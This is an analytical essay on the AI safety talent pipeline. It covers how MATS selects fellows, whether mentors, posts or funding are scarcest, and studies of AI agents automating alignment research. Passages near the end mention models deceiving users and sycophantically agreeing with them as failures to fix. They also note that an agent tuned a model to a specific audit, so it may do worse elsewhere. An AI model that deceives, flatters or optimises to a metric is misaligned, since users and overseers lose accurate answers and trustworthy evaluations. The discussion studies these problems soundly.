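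The score seems best at identifying people whom mentors would not want. Mentors ranked almost none of the finalists with the lowest scores. Each research group also received recommendations generated by language models on its applicants. The groups almost never ranked anyone with a recommendation to reject, but they ranked only about 3% of the people with a positive recommendation.

Mentors were still interested in some applicants below the cut-off. MATS let 118 applicants with lower scores into the final stage, and mentors ranked 11% of them, or about 13 people. One reason may be that mentors want different skills, so a single score can't suit them all equally well. Interpretability groups gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, whereas control and oversight groups preferred software engineering and soft skills.

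### What predicts mentors' ratings

Agreement with mentors' choices doesn't show that the choices were good. Checking that requires a measure of how fellows performed, and the closest MATS has is the average of four ratings that mentors give them during the programme. The ratings cover skill in their research area, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission.

MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares these ratings with applicants' scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, in three earlier cohorts. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares the ratings in those cohorts with everything measurable in the application, including education, the coding score and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' marks.

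| Cohort | How often an admitted applicant had a higher coding score than a rejected one | Correlation between coding score and mentors' ratings | Variance in ratings explained by all application data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 71% | −0.11 | 8% |
| Summer 2025 | 70% | −0.18 | 34% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 78% | +0.02 | 26% |

Applicants who did well on the coding test were more likely to get into MATS, but mentors did not rate them more highly afterwards. The analysis recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

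Two of the three figures for explained variance in the last column are higher than the maximum of about 25% given in the analysis's main summary. The figures probably overstate how well applications predict ratings, because a model with many predictors and few people fits partly by chance. The models for the two later cohorts had at least seven predictors and only 67 and 55 fellows. Seven meaningless predictors would explain about 11% and 13% of the variance in groups of those sizes. In the first cohort, three meaningless predictors would explain about 5%, so the actual 8% is hardly better than chance.

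References did not help much either. In the LessWrong exchange about the top 20, one participant wanted employers to call personal references more often. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from winter 2025–26. The 32 with a reference from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10 from their mentors, compared with 7.31 for the rest, but the reference explained no additional variance once the model included the reviewers' marks. Fellows with references from academic machine learning averaged half a point less than the others. The analysis tests only where the referee worked, and employers might learn much more from a frank phone call.

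### Why the ratings are hard to interpret

Mentors rate only the people who were admitted, which leads to *range restriction*: a correlation weakens when we observe only people who already scored well. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants on coding and research experience, which are unrelated, then adds the two scores with equal weight and admits the top 6%. If the total has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance among all applicants, the coding score alone has a correlation of 0.35 among all applicants but only 0.08 among those admitted.

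The correlation falls because everyone admitted has a high total score. A mediocre coder gets in only with outstanding research experience, so among those admitted, the coding score is a weak guide to who is better overall. With 70 fellows, chance typically moves a correlation by 0.12, so a true correlation of 0.08 would be nearly impossible to detect.

Range restriction probably doesn't explain the whole result. The three correlations in the table average about −0.09, which is lower than chance would usually produce if the true value were 0.08. The coding test was therefore probably a weaker predictor than the one in the example. But the data contain few people who can't code, so they don't show that MATS could admit such people and get the same results. The test could still be useful for excluding unsuitable applicants, even if it doesn't help rank the rest.

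The mentor ratings are also crude. In MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor, labelled "overall quality", accounts for 60–69% of the variance in the four ratings. If the ratings were unrelated, the largest factor would account for only about 25%. The 60–69% range implies an average correlation of about 0.5–0.6 between pairs of ratings.

The analysis attributes this to a *halo effect*, in which a mentor who likes a fellow's work rates them higher on everything. People who are good at one of these things may also tend to be good at the others. Either way, the ratings would not reliably distinguish a fellow who opens up new lines of research from one who carries out a mentor's plan very well. Between 22% and 40% of each cohort also averaged at least 8 out of 10, so a fellow who might become exceptional can look much like one who is merely very good.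 Mentors give these ratings within months, and nobody has shown that the ratings predict who will stand out years later.

### How many of the best applicants miss out

Chance makes application data look more informative than they are, while range restriction and noisy ratings make them look less informative. A correlation of about 0.5 between assessment and true performance is a reasonable working assumption. It means that the assessment explains about 25% of the variance in performance.

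Suppose that 2,200 people apply, that assessment scores and performance both follow normal distributions, and that the fellowship admits the 6% with the highest scores. The cut-off is then 1.55 standard deviations above the average score. A person whose true performance is t standard deviations above average gets in with probability

Φ((0.5 × t − 1.55) / √(1 − 0.5²)),

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. Someone 2.7 standard deviations above average, which is typical of the top 1%, has about a 40% chance of admission.

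| Correlation between assessment and performance | Share of the true top 6% rejected | Share of the true top 1% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 84% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 59% | 34% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the fellowship rejects about 13 of the 22 best applicants. It rejects slightly fewer than half of those at least three standard deviations above average, but a pool of this size has only about three of them.

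When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd, now its chief executive, wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. Rejected applicants can apply again or go to another fellowship, but if other programmes rely on the same kinds of evidence, they are likely to overlook many of the same people.

We can use the same model to compare wider recruitment with better assessment. If the number of applicants doubles to 4,400 and the number of places stays the same, the fellowship admits about 12 people who meet the old top-1% standard instead of nine. If it keeps the original 2,200 applicants but raises the correlation from 0.5 to 0.7, it admits between 14 and 15.

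Better assessment could still cost more than it is worth. If it required a $2,000 paid work trial for each applicant, testing everyone would cost $4.4 million, or more than $700,000 for each additional top-1% fellow. Testing only the 804 finalists would cost about $1.6 million but would miss anyone the fellowship had already dropped. All of these trials are also short, so if exceptional skill takes years to show, as the LessWrong participant claimed, there may be no affordable test that reaches 0.7.

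According to the analysis, ranking applicants within the top fifth is "largely guesswork", and MATS can at best identify the people least likely to succeed. This is a serious limitation because AI safety employers want exceptional people.

### Does the applicant pool set the ceiling?

MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* nevertheless claims that the quality of fellows depends more on the applicant pool than on how MATS chooses from it. It bases this on mentors' ratings, which stayed roughly flat while MATS grew and changed its selection process.

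| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating | Share rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

Average ratings were roughly flat across the first three cohorts. The fourth cohort averaged about 0.3 points higher than the first, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and was the first for which MATS added central review to the mentors' own. In the pool model, a shift of that size in underlying skill would roughly double the number of people above a very high standard. But the rise may well have causes other than central review, since some of the mentors were different and MATS measured ratings in slightly different ways.

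Even if the ratings had been perfectly flat, this would fit several explanations:

- Mentors may grade fellows against the others they are currently working with. If every cohort were better than the last, the average could still stay near 7.
- MATS may have attracted better applicants and used the improvement to admit more people at the same standard. The analysis acknowledges that holding quality steady while growing is an achievement.
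- Ratings may depend mostly on what happens after admission, such as how well the fellow and mentor get on and whether the project works. Neither a better pool nor better selection would then change them much.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the finding that applications predict performance poorly. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, the people MATS admits perform on average about one standard deviation better than the average applicant. Perfect selection from the same pool would raise that to two. The pool would therefore contain much stronger researchers than the fellows MATS gets, and the quality of its information about applicants would be limiting MATS. The pool could be the limit only if selection were already nearly perfect, and nobody claims that it is.

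None of this shows that the pool is good enough. To test that claim, MATS could ask mentors to rate anonymised work from several cohorts on one scale, which would stop them from grading people against their current colleagues. An easier check would use ratings only from mentors who had taught several cohorts, so that a change of raters could not affect the result.

### Does harder competition pick better people?

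The comments on Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders* contain a long argument about the quality of MATS fellows. Kidd thought the field could grow without lowering its standards, because funders and programmes can turn away weak applicants. He claimed that the bar at MATS had risen with every cohort for four years.

He reported that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% counting only people who finished the application. (The 4.3% is comparable with the 5.7% for 2026 because both are shares of all first-stage applicants.) MATS had also become stricter with mentors, accepting all of them in 2022 but only 27% for the winter 2025–26 programme. He added that fellows' coding scores, mentors' ratings and job placements had consistently improved.

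The May analysis only partly supports him. Mentors' ratings did not rise consistently over the three cohorts from summer 2024 to summer 2025, although Kidd was also comparing these cohorts with earlier ones that the analysis leaves out. Coding scores may have risen, but they did not predict mentors' ratings. Another commenter pointed out that a lower acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that fellows are getting better, and Kidd agreed that he hadn't meant it as proof.

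Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, thought it obvious that the median fellow had got worse. He claimed that half the fellows could not really explain, by the end of the programme, why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disagreed but accepted part of Habryka's explanation. More and more mentors mainly want people who can do machine-learning research, so fellows can score well with their mentors while knowing less about the wider problem. Kidd considered this a good thing. He also believed that the share of fellows who connect theory with new research had fallen, though the number of such fellows had generally risen as the programme grew.

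Simon Lermen took part in the fourth cohort and again in the eighth, in summer 2025. He met excellent people in the eighth but guessed that overall quality had slipped slightly. Fewer people greatly impressed him than in the fourth cohort, though the fourth had also included more people who were very incompetent.

If Lermen is right, selection may have narrowed the range of fellows at both ends, which could make exceptional fellows much rarer. Suppose the earlier fellows averaged 0.3 standard deviations lower than the later ones but had a standard deviation 25% larger. The share of fellows more than three standard deviations above the later average would then have been about three times as large in the earlier group. Mentors' average ratings would have improved while the programme produced fewer exceptional researchers per fellow. However, Lermen's impression is one person's memory of two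 groups two years apart, and he may have been easier to impress when he was new to the field.

Habryka's broader objection is that competition changes how applicants behave. Some of the people a field rejects stay, learn what selectors look for and work on producing it, which makes every signal less informative. Kidd answered that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower MATS's standards, but applicants can learn to look better without pressuring him.

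If applicants were equally able in both years and the assessment's correlation with performance stayed at 0.5, reducing the admission rate from 33% to 4.3% would raise the average fellow from 0.55 to 1.06 standard deviations above the average applicant. Gaming would cancel the whole gain if it lowered the correlation to about 0.26. That is a large drop, but it could happen with written applications now that a language model can help anyone polish them.

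Some MATS applicants cheated on a test of research taste and got high scores, though mentors rarely ranked them. Applications that a detector rated as having more AI-written text also tended to do worse. So the selectors caught some attempts to game the process, but nobody can count the ones they missed. People who had applied before did better than first-time applicants, mostly because they got through the early stages more often. They may have become better researchers, or better at applying.

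Another commenter observed that investment banks and trading firms still seem to hire well, even though they attract plenty of applicants who are skilled at making a good impression. But a trading firm soon finds out whether a new employee makes money. Much AI safety work is hard to judge, so the people selecting researchers get little chance to learn from their mistakes.

Several people suggested indirectly that this kind of competition works against independent thinkers. Habryka expected a programme that supplies large employers to face pressure to produce "line-worker talent" rather than people who could lead. One applicant without a technical background found few mentors willing to support someone who wanted time to think and write before settling on a question. A MATS mentor noted that even when mentors want fellows to think carefully, fellows' careers benefit most from projects that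 other people can easily judge.

The incentive is strongest for fellows who still need to impress an employer or win further funding. Kidd replied that the pressure might not be that great, because MATS had accepted 75% of the fellows in its latest programme into a six-month extension. The mentor had begun to choose people who seemed content to spend the whole fellowship thinking and finish with little to show for it.

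## Are mentors, posts or money the narrowest point in AI safety now?

Fellows who impress a mentor still need to find an employer, and many employers say they lack people to supervise new staff. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. Its write-up summarises impressions without counting how many interviewees held each view.

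By their account, plenty of talented juniors are entering the field, but a senior researcher can mentor only a few before the mentoring gets worse, even if there is money for more. Organisations that can't spare anyone to train newcomers hire only people who can set their own research agenda and contribute almost at once. Hiring mistakes would also do them serious harm, so they rely most on having worked with a candidate or on the word of a trusted colleague who has.

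Interviewees said three-month fellowships were often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision. Some therefore wanted longer trials. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

Each employer's caution makes sense, but if they are all cautious, the field trains few new supervisors. Suppose 100 senior researchers each supervise two juniors, training takes five years, and half of the juniors become able to supervise others. If nobody leaves, the field has 200 seniors after five years and 400 after ten. With one junior each, it has 150 and then 225. If employers hire only people who are already senior, it stays at 100. With four juniors each, it would have 300 after five years if half still succeeded, but 200, the same as with two juniors each, if less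 supervision per junior cut that share to a quarter.

Some large organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal rules on headcount stopped them. AI companies also use their own engineers, who already know the company's systems, to fill many of the jobs that involve building safety methods into products. More mentors or donations would not open those posts to outsiders.

### What the hiring figures rest on

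*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring, expects 2,000–2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. McAleese counted about 600 technical safety researchers in 2025, so the 2026 fellows would outnumber them by more than three to one.

About 80% of alumni are said to work in AI safety. If that held for 2,000 fellows, 1,600 would need posts, but a field of 600 people growing by 21% a year, as McAleese estimated, adds only about 126. His count may be too low, and some fellows go on to another fellowship. Even so, either the field is growing much faster than he estimated or far fewer than 80% of the 2026 fellows will find work in it.

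The review's claims differ a good deal in what supports them:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| 2,000–2,500 fellows finish in 2026 | No stated source |
| Many research fellowships admit under 3% of applicants | The reviewer's own unpublished research |
| Many research fellowships leave places unfilled | No stated source |
| At least a few governance fellowships leave places unfilled | The reviewer's own unpublished research |
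| 30–60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers | A former grantmaker's rough estimate |
| Too few senior researchers can supervise juniors | The MATS interviews, and research by BlueDot, a training organisation |

The reviewer had been in the field for four months and warns that much of the material comes from MATS, Kidd and staff at Coefficient Giving. The review therefore does not independently confirm what MATS heard in its interviews.

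An admission rate of 3% also can't be typical of the places on offer, because filling 2,000 places at that rate would take about 67,000 applications, 30 times as many as MATS received for summer 2026. The bigger programmes must admit a larger share, as MATS does, and people who apply to several programmes have a better chance of getting into at least one than any one programme's admission rate suggests.

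The unfilled places are more informative, if the reports are right. A programme short only of places would fill them all. Selectors who leave some empty presumably think the next applicant isn't worth the stipend and a mentor's time. But selectors judge applicants poorly, so some of the people they reject would have done well, and giving one of them an empty place wouldn't take it from anyone else.

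### Eighty-seven people who wanted to mentor

MATS's records offer a test of the claim that mentors are scarce. For winter 2024–25, MATS planned to take about 80 fellows. Eighty-seven people applied to be mentors and together asked for 223 fellows, nearly three for every planned place. For the following summer, 115 people applied to mentor.

Twelve advisers from across the field rated MATS's mentor applicants from 1 to 10, mostly within their own specialities. MATS generally accepted applicants who averaged at least 7, and accepted some between 5 and 7 to keep a range of research topics. It set these cut-offs partly to end up with about 80 fellows, so some of the applicants it rejected may still have been good enough to mentor. It accepted 38 mentors, including 11 of 18 applicants in oversight and control but only 7 of 24 in interpretability.

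Yet some of the accepted mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them. MATS gave more fellows to other mentors and turned to its waiting list, but still finished with 77 fellows instead of 80. Many of the mentors it had rejected had wanted fellows.

Willing mentors and scarce senior researchers are overlapping but different groups. A MATS mentor volunteers to guide about two fellows for a few months, with help from MATS's research managers, whereas an employer needs someone who will direct a junior researcher for years and answer for the results. Someone with a few years' research experience might mentor well without being ready for that role. A senior researcher at an AI company can also mentor MATS fellows without having a post to offer them.

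Fellowships as a whole probably depend on many mentors whom employers would not call senior. With two fellows per mentor, 2,000 fellows would need 1,000 mentors, or 500 if each mentored twice a year. Even 500 would be most of McAleese's 600 technical researchers.

The mentor applications are therefore evidence against the broad claim that nobody has time to teach newcomers, but there may still be a shortage of people who can take long-term responsibility for those newcomers. MATS could find out how much a mentor's standing matters by comparing the later work of similar fellows whose mentors the advisers rated 6 or 8. If the difference were small, MATS could take on many more mentors immediately.

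Some supervision may not require an outstanding researcher. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers among the hardest people to find, but argues that they don't need to be great researchers. If managers handle planning, feedback and progress, senior researchers can spend more time choosing problems and judging results. Similarly, the consultancies that did well in the alignment work trial wanted a senior outsider to set their direction, not to manage their staff.

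### Would more organisations help?

In 2023, soon after founding Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn proposed a different remedy, starting more organisations. From Apollo's first hiring round and conversations with other recruiters, he guessed that the field had between two and 20 times as many suitable people as it could employ. The low figure covers people who could contribute within about a month, and the high one includes those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He said he had no solid method for the estimate and was biased as a founder.

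Hobbhahn thought the field would lose little even if organisations failed, because most of their staff would otherwise not be working on safety and could take what they had learned to another group. He suggested starter grants for groups of up to five, at $100,000–300,000 per person for about a year.

He answered the objection that mentors were the real bottleneck by arguing that every mentor had once been a junior and that people learn to lead research by doing it. He added that many capable mentors had well-paid jobs at large companies, where teaching newcomers had little appeal, and that new organisations would give more people a reason and a chance to supervise.

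One reader replied that a capable founder could probably do more good as a manager in an existing organisation, since large organisations can grow at the same percentage rate as small ones. Hobbhahn thought this depended on how fast existing organisations were hiring and whether they would let the founder pursue a different line of research.

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, was also reluctant to back new organisations at the time. It had only one person working mainly on technical research grants. She explained that new organisations, especially those with young and inexperienced founders, often ran into complications, so she held them to a higher standard than other applicants. Three years later the funder, now Coefficient Giving, is looking for founders itself through *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives.

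Hobbhahn's guess is about people an employer could reasonably hire, a much lower standard than exceptional skill, so a large surplus of them does not show that employers are turning away many exceptional people. But new organisations may hire people whom established ones reject, and some of those people may turn out far better than their applications suggested.

Founders also come largely from the already small pool of people who can supervise junior researchers. When a researcher who supervised two juniors leaves to found a group, the field gains training capacity if they go on to supervise six, but loses some if they spend two years on fundraising, payroll and office leases instead.

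### Money that waits for evaluators

When the LessWrong participants debated longer trials for researchers, the main reason given for not funding them was a lack of money. That explanation is much weaker now. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

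A single grant can now pay for a large research group. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round of a government programme with £27 million in total funding.

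The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists 11 funders. Its figures add up to about $550 million given in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026. These totals count some money twice because funders give to one another, and many of the figures are the compiler's best guesses. The $350 million estimate for the adviser Longview Philanthropy, for example, comes from doubling the increase in a running total over about half a year.

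$1 billion would support about 3,300 people for a year at $300,000 each, the top of Hobbhahn's range. McAleese counted 1,100 people in technical and non-technical work combined. Computing can be expensive, so the real number of posts would be lower, but the field as a whole can probably afford to try people out for five years.

Funders also need people to decide where the money goes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, estimates that a new colleague would direct more than $30 million in their first year and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving routinely hires fewer people than it planned to in a hiring round. When a strong candidate declines, it often hires nobody instead, and the money that person would have directed usually goes unspent for another year.

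One reader found this hard to believe and could name five organisations that could put another $10 million to good use, including METR, Apollo and MATS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also manages to distribute millions of dollars after temporary evaluators spend a month or two reviewing applicants.

The grantmaker gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It might want donors other than Coefficient Giving. It might use more money well, but not as well as the funder's other options. Or it might be waiting for an investigation that nobody had time to do. Only the last reason is a shortage of evaluators. The second results from the funder's high standard, which a funder with money left over could lower.

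Coefficient Giving has sped up some of its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder still says staff time is the main limit on how much it can do. Faster decisions let it give out more money, but they leave less time to notice an unusual candidate or a weak plan.

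The estimate of 30–60 grantmakers worldwide took 20 minutes to produce, and the person who made it had low confidence in it. The *ai safety funder bulletin* lists about 110 full-time staff at AI safety funders, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving, but some of the 110 don't investigate grants. On either count, each person is responsible for many millions of dollars a year.

Some evaluators can come from outside the small group of senior researchers. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker said that generalist roles often suit recent graduates and gave four colleagues as examples, though another reader noted that all four went to Harvard or Oxford. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises a stream for fellows to work as junior grantmakers. But a funder can take on only so many juniors before it needs more experienced managers, so the shortage of supervisors affects grantmaking too.

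### What AI companies can offer

Safety charities compete with some of the world's most valuable companies for senior people. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and many of its 5,300 employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares. At that valuation, 0.001% of the company is worth $15 million.

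New companies are bidding for the same people. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count of 29 independent AI laboratories that raised $23 billion over two years. That averages $11.5 billion a year, more than six times what the funders in the bulletin expect to give in 2026. Some of this money may pay for safety research. Safe Superintelligence, which has reportedly raised $8 billion, says its only product will be a safe system, although it also intends to advance what AI can do.

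Pay therefore differs mostly by kind of employer. A safety researcher at Anthropic presumably owns shares, as does a colleague who makes its models more capable. Someone who does similar work at a charity or university may give up a fortune.

Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to consider higher salaries "to compete for top talent". In the short run, higher pay will partly move existing senior people between organizations, but it could also attract able people who would have chosen another field.

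The new wealth may also make charities easier to staff. Someone who has sold shares worth several million dollars gives up less by taking an ordinary salary, and has the savings to risk founding an organisation. Coefficient Giving thinks that many people at the leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Many Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027, so any such moves may only be starting.

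It would also bring in more donations. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company plans to put another 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Donors will spend much of this on other causes, such as global health, and whatever goes to AI safety will need evaluators too.

Funding from such donors depends on how well the AI industry does. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted got 10% from a chatbot and thought the true chance might be higher. If the chance were 10% in every two-year period, a newcomer starting five years of training would face about a 23% chance of a crash before finishing. A funder can remove much of this risk by setting aside all five years' money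 at the start.

### What happens to a skill during five years of training

A trainee also has to guess how much demand there will be for their skills when the training ends. The organisations that MATS interviewed expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors to write code and run experiments, and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. They mostly want iterators now, but a majority of the technical organisations expect connectors, who open up new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years.

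AI coding tools already help senior engineers more than juniors, because senior engineers notice when generated code is poorly designed and can tell the system how to fix it. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and somebody then has to rewrite it. When a reader asked how well the forecasts in the previous round of interviews had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked, but its impression was that the categories of researcher still made sense.

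Two studies from 2026 tested which parts of research AI agents can take over. Both used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, as their main agent but reached very different results.

### Agents against 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents problems whose solutions a computer can score. The problems were ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to reduce it in a small model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw the resulting score. It then tried again with access to the other agents' results.

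A method's score on each of several tests was the share of the possible improvement it achieved,

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before),

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that left any test no better than before scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

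For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures. The participants submitted 30 ideas, which Chen and colleagues implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $128 in fees, and eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. The agents' fees don't include the cost of computing for the training runs or of building the system.

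Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers couldn't see how their ideas scored and then improve them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above average. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would score about one standard deviation above average. Chance cannot explain all of the agents' result, because for all ten failures their top method also improved on the untrained model in a test the agents had never seen.

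Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs with a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This is some evidence against the view that research judgement will keep its value, because choosing a promising approach is part of that judgement. But people had still chosen the failures and the tests. The researchers were moderately experienced, and Chen and colleagues say they may not represent the strongest people in the field.

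In an early test on a much larger model, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent spent about 60 hours looking for data to train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on a behavioural audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The agent had optimised for that audit, so the model may do worse on problems the audit does not cover.

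### When nobody can score the answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions with no score to optimise in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took one question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent with about six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing credit. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper.

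Both reviews were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, and their literature reviews impressed the researchers. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five.

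Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later criticised. The agents needed to rethink the study in response, but they mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Neither agent spent half of its model budget. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed nearly all the same failures in a repeat of one question.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. Before the test, they asked 12 collaborators for predictions, and nine of the 11 who answered about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. So even people who study these systems can misjudge which research skills will stay scarce over the next few months, let alone the next five years.

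Together, the studies suggest that agents can replace much of the work on a problem once somebody has defined success in a way a computer can check. They are much weaker at deciding what would count as an answer and when to abandon an approach. Much alignment research depends on these decisions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are hard to supervise, so automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. The field would then be wrongly confident that it had aligned a new system.

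### The return on a long training path

Automation can make long training a bad investment even if the skill is valuable today. Suppose someone trains for either one or five years and then hopes to use the skill for 20 years. Suppose also that each year, from the start of training, automation has a fixed chance of making the skill worthless. The table shows how many years they can expect to use it.

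| Yearly chance that the skill becomes worthless | After one year of training | After five years of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 1.3 |

At 20% a year, five years of training yields little more than one year of use. A person who expects this has good reason not to start training, and a funder has good reason not to pay for it. The field could then run short of people with that skill well before agents could fully replace them.

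Rosen's argument about superstars, applied to research, implies that the calculation can go the other way for someone who learns to direct agents. If good judgement raises the share of projects with a useful result from 10% to 15%, a researcher who completes four projects a year gains one extra useful result every five years. The same researcher directing agents through 200 projects a year would gain ten extra useful results every year.

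The time it takes to check results limits how many projects a person can run with AI agents. If each result takes a day to check, 200 projects fill most of a working year. Convincing mistakes by agents slow the checking and make people who can find them more valuable. The best investment may therefore be training people to choose questions, design tests and recognise bad results, with less time spent running experiments by hand.

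People have usually learned that judgement by running experiments for someone more senior. If agents do that work, employers lose one of their main reasons to hire juniors, and the shortage of supervisors could get worse as today's seniors leave. But agents might also speed up this learning. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents tried about 150 methods on a single failure within two days. A newcomer who predicted each result before seeing it would get far more feedback than from a few months of their own experiments, though only on problems that already have a score.
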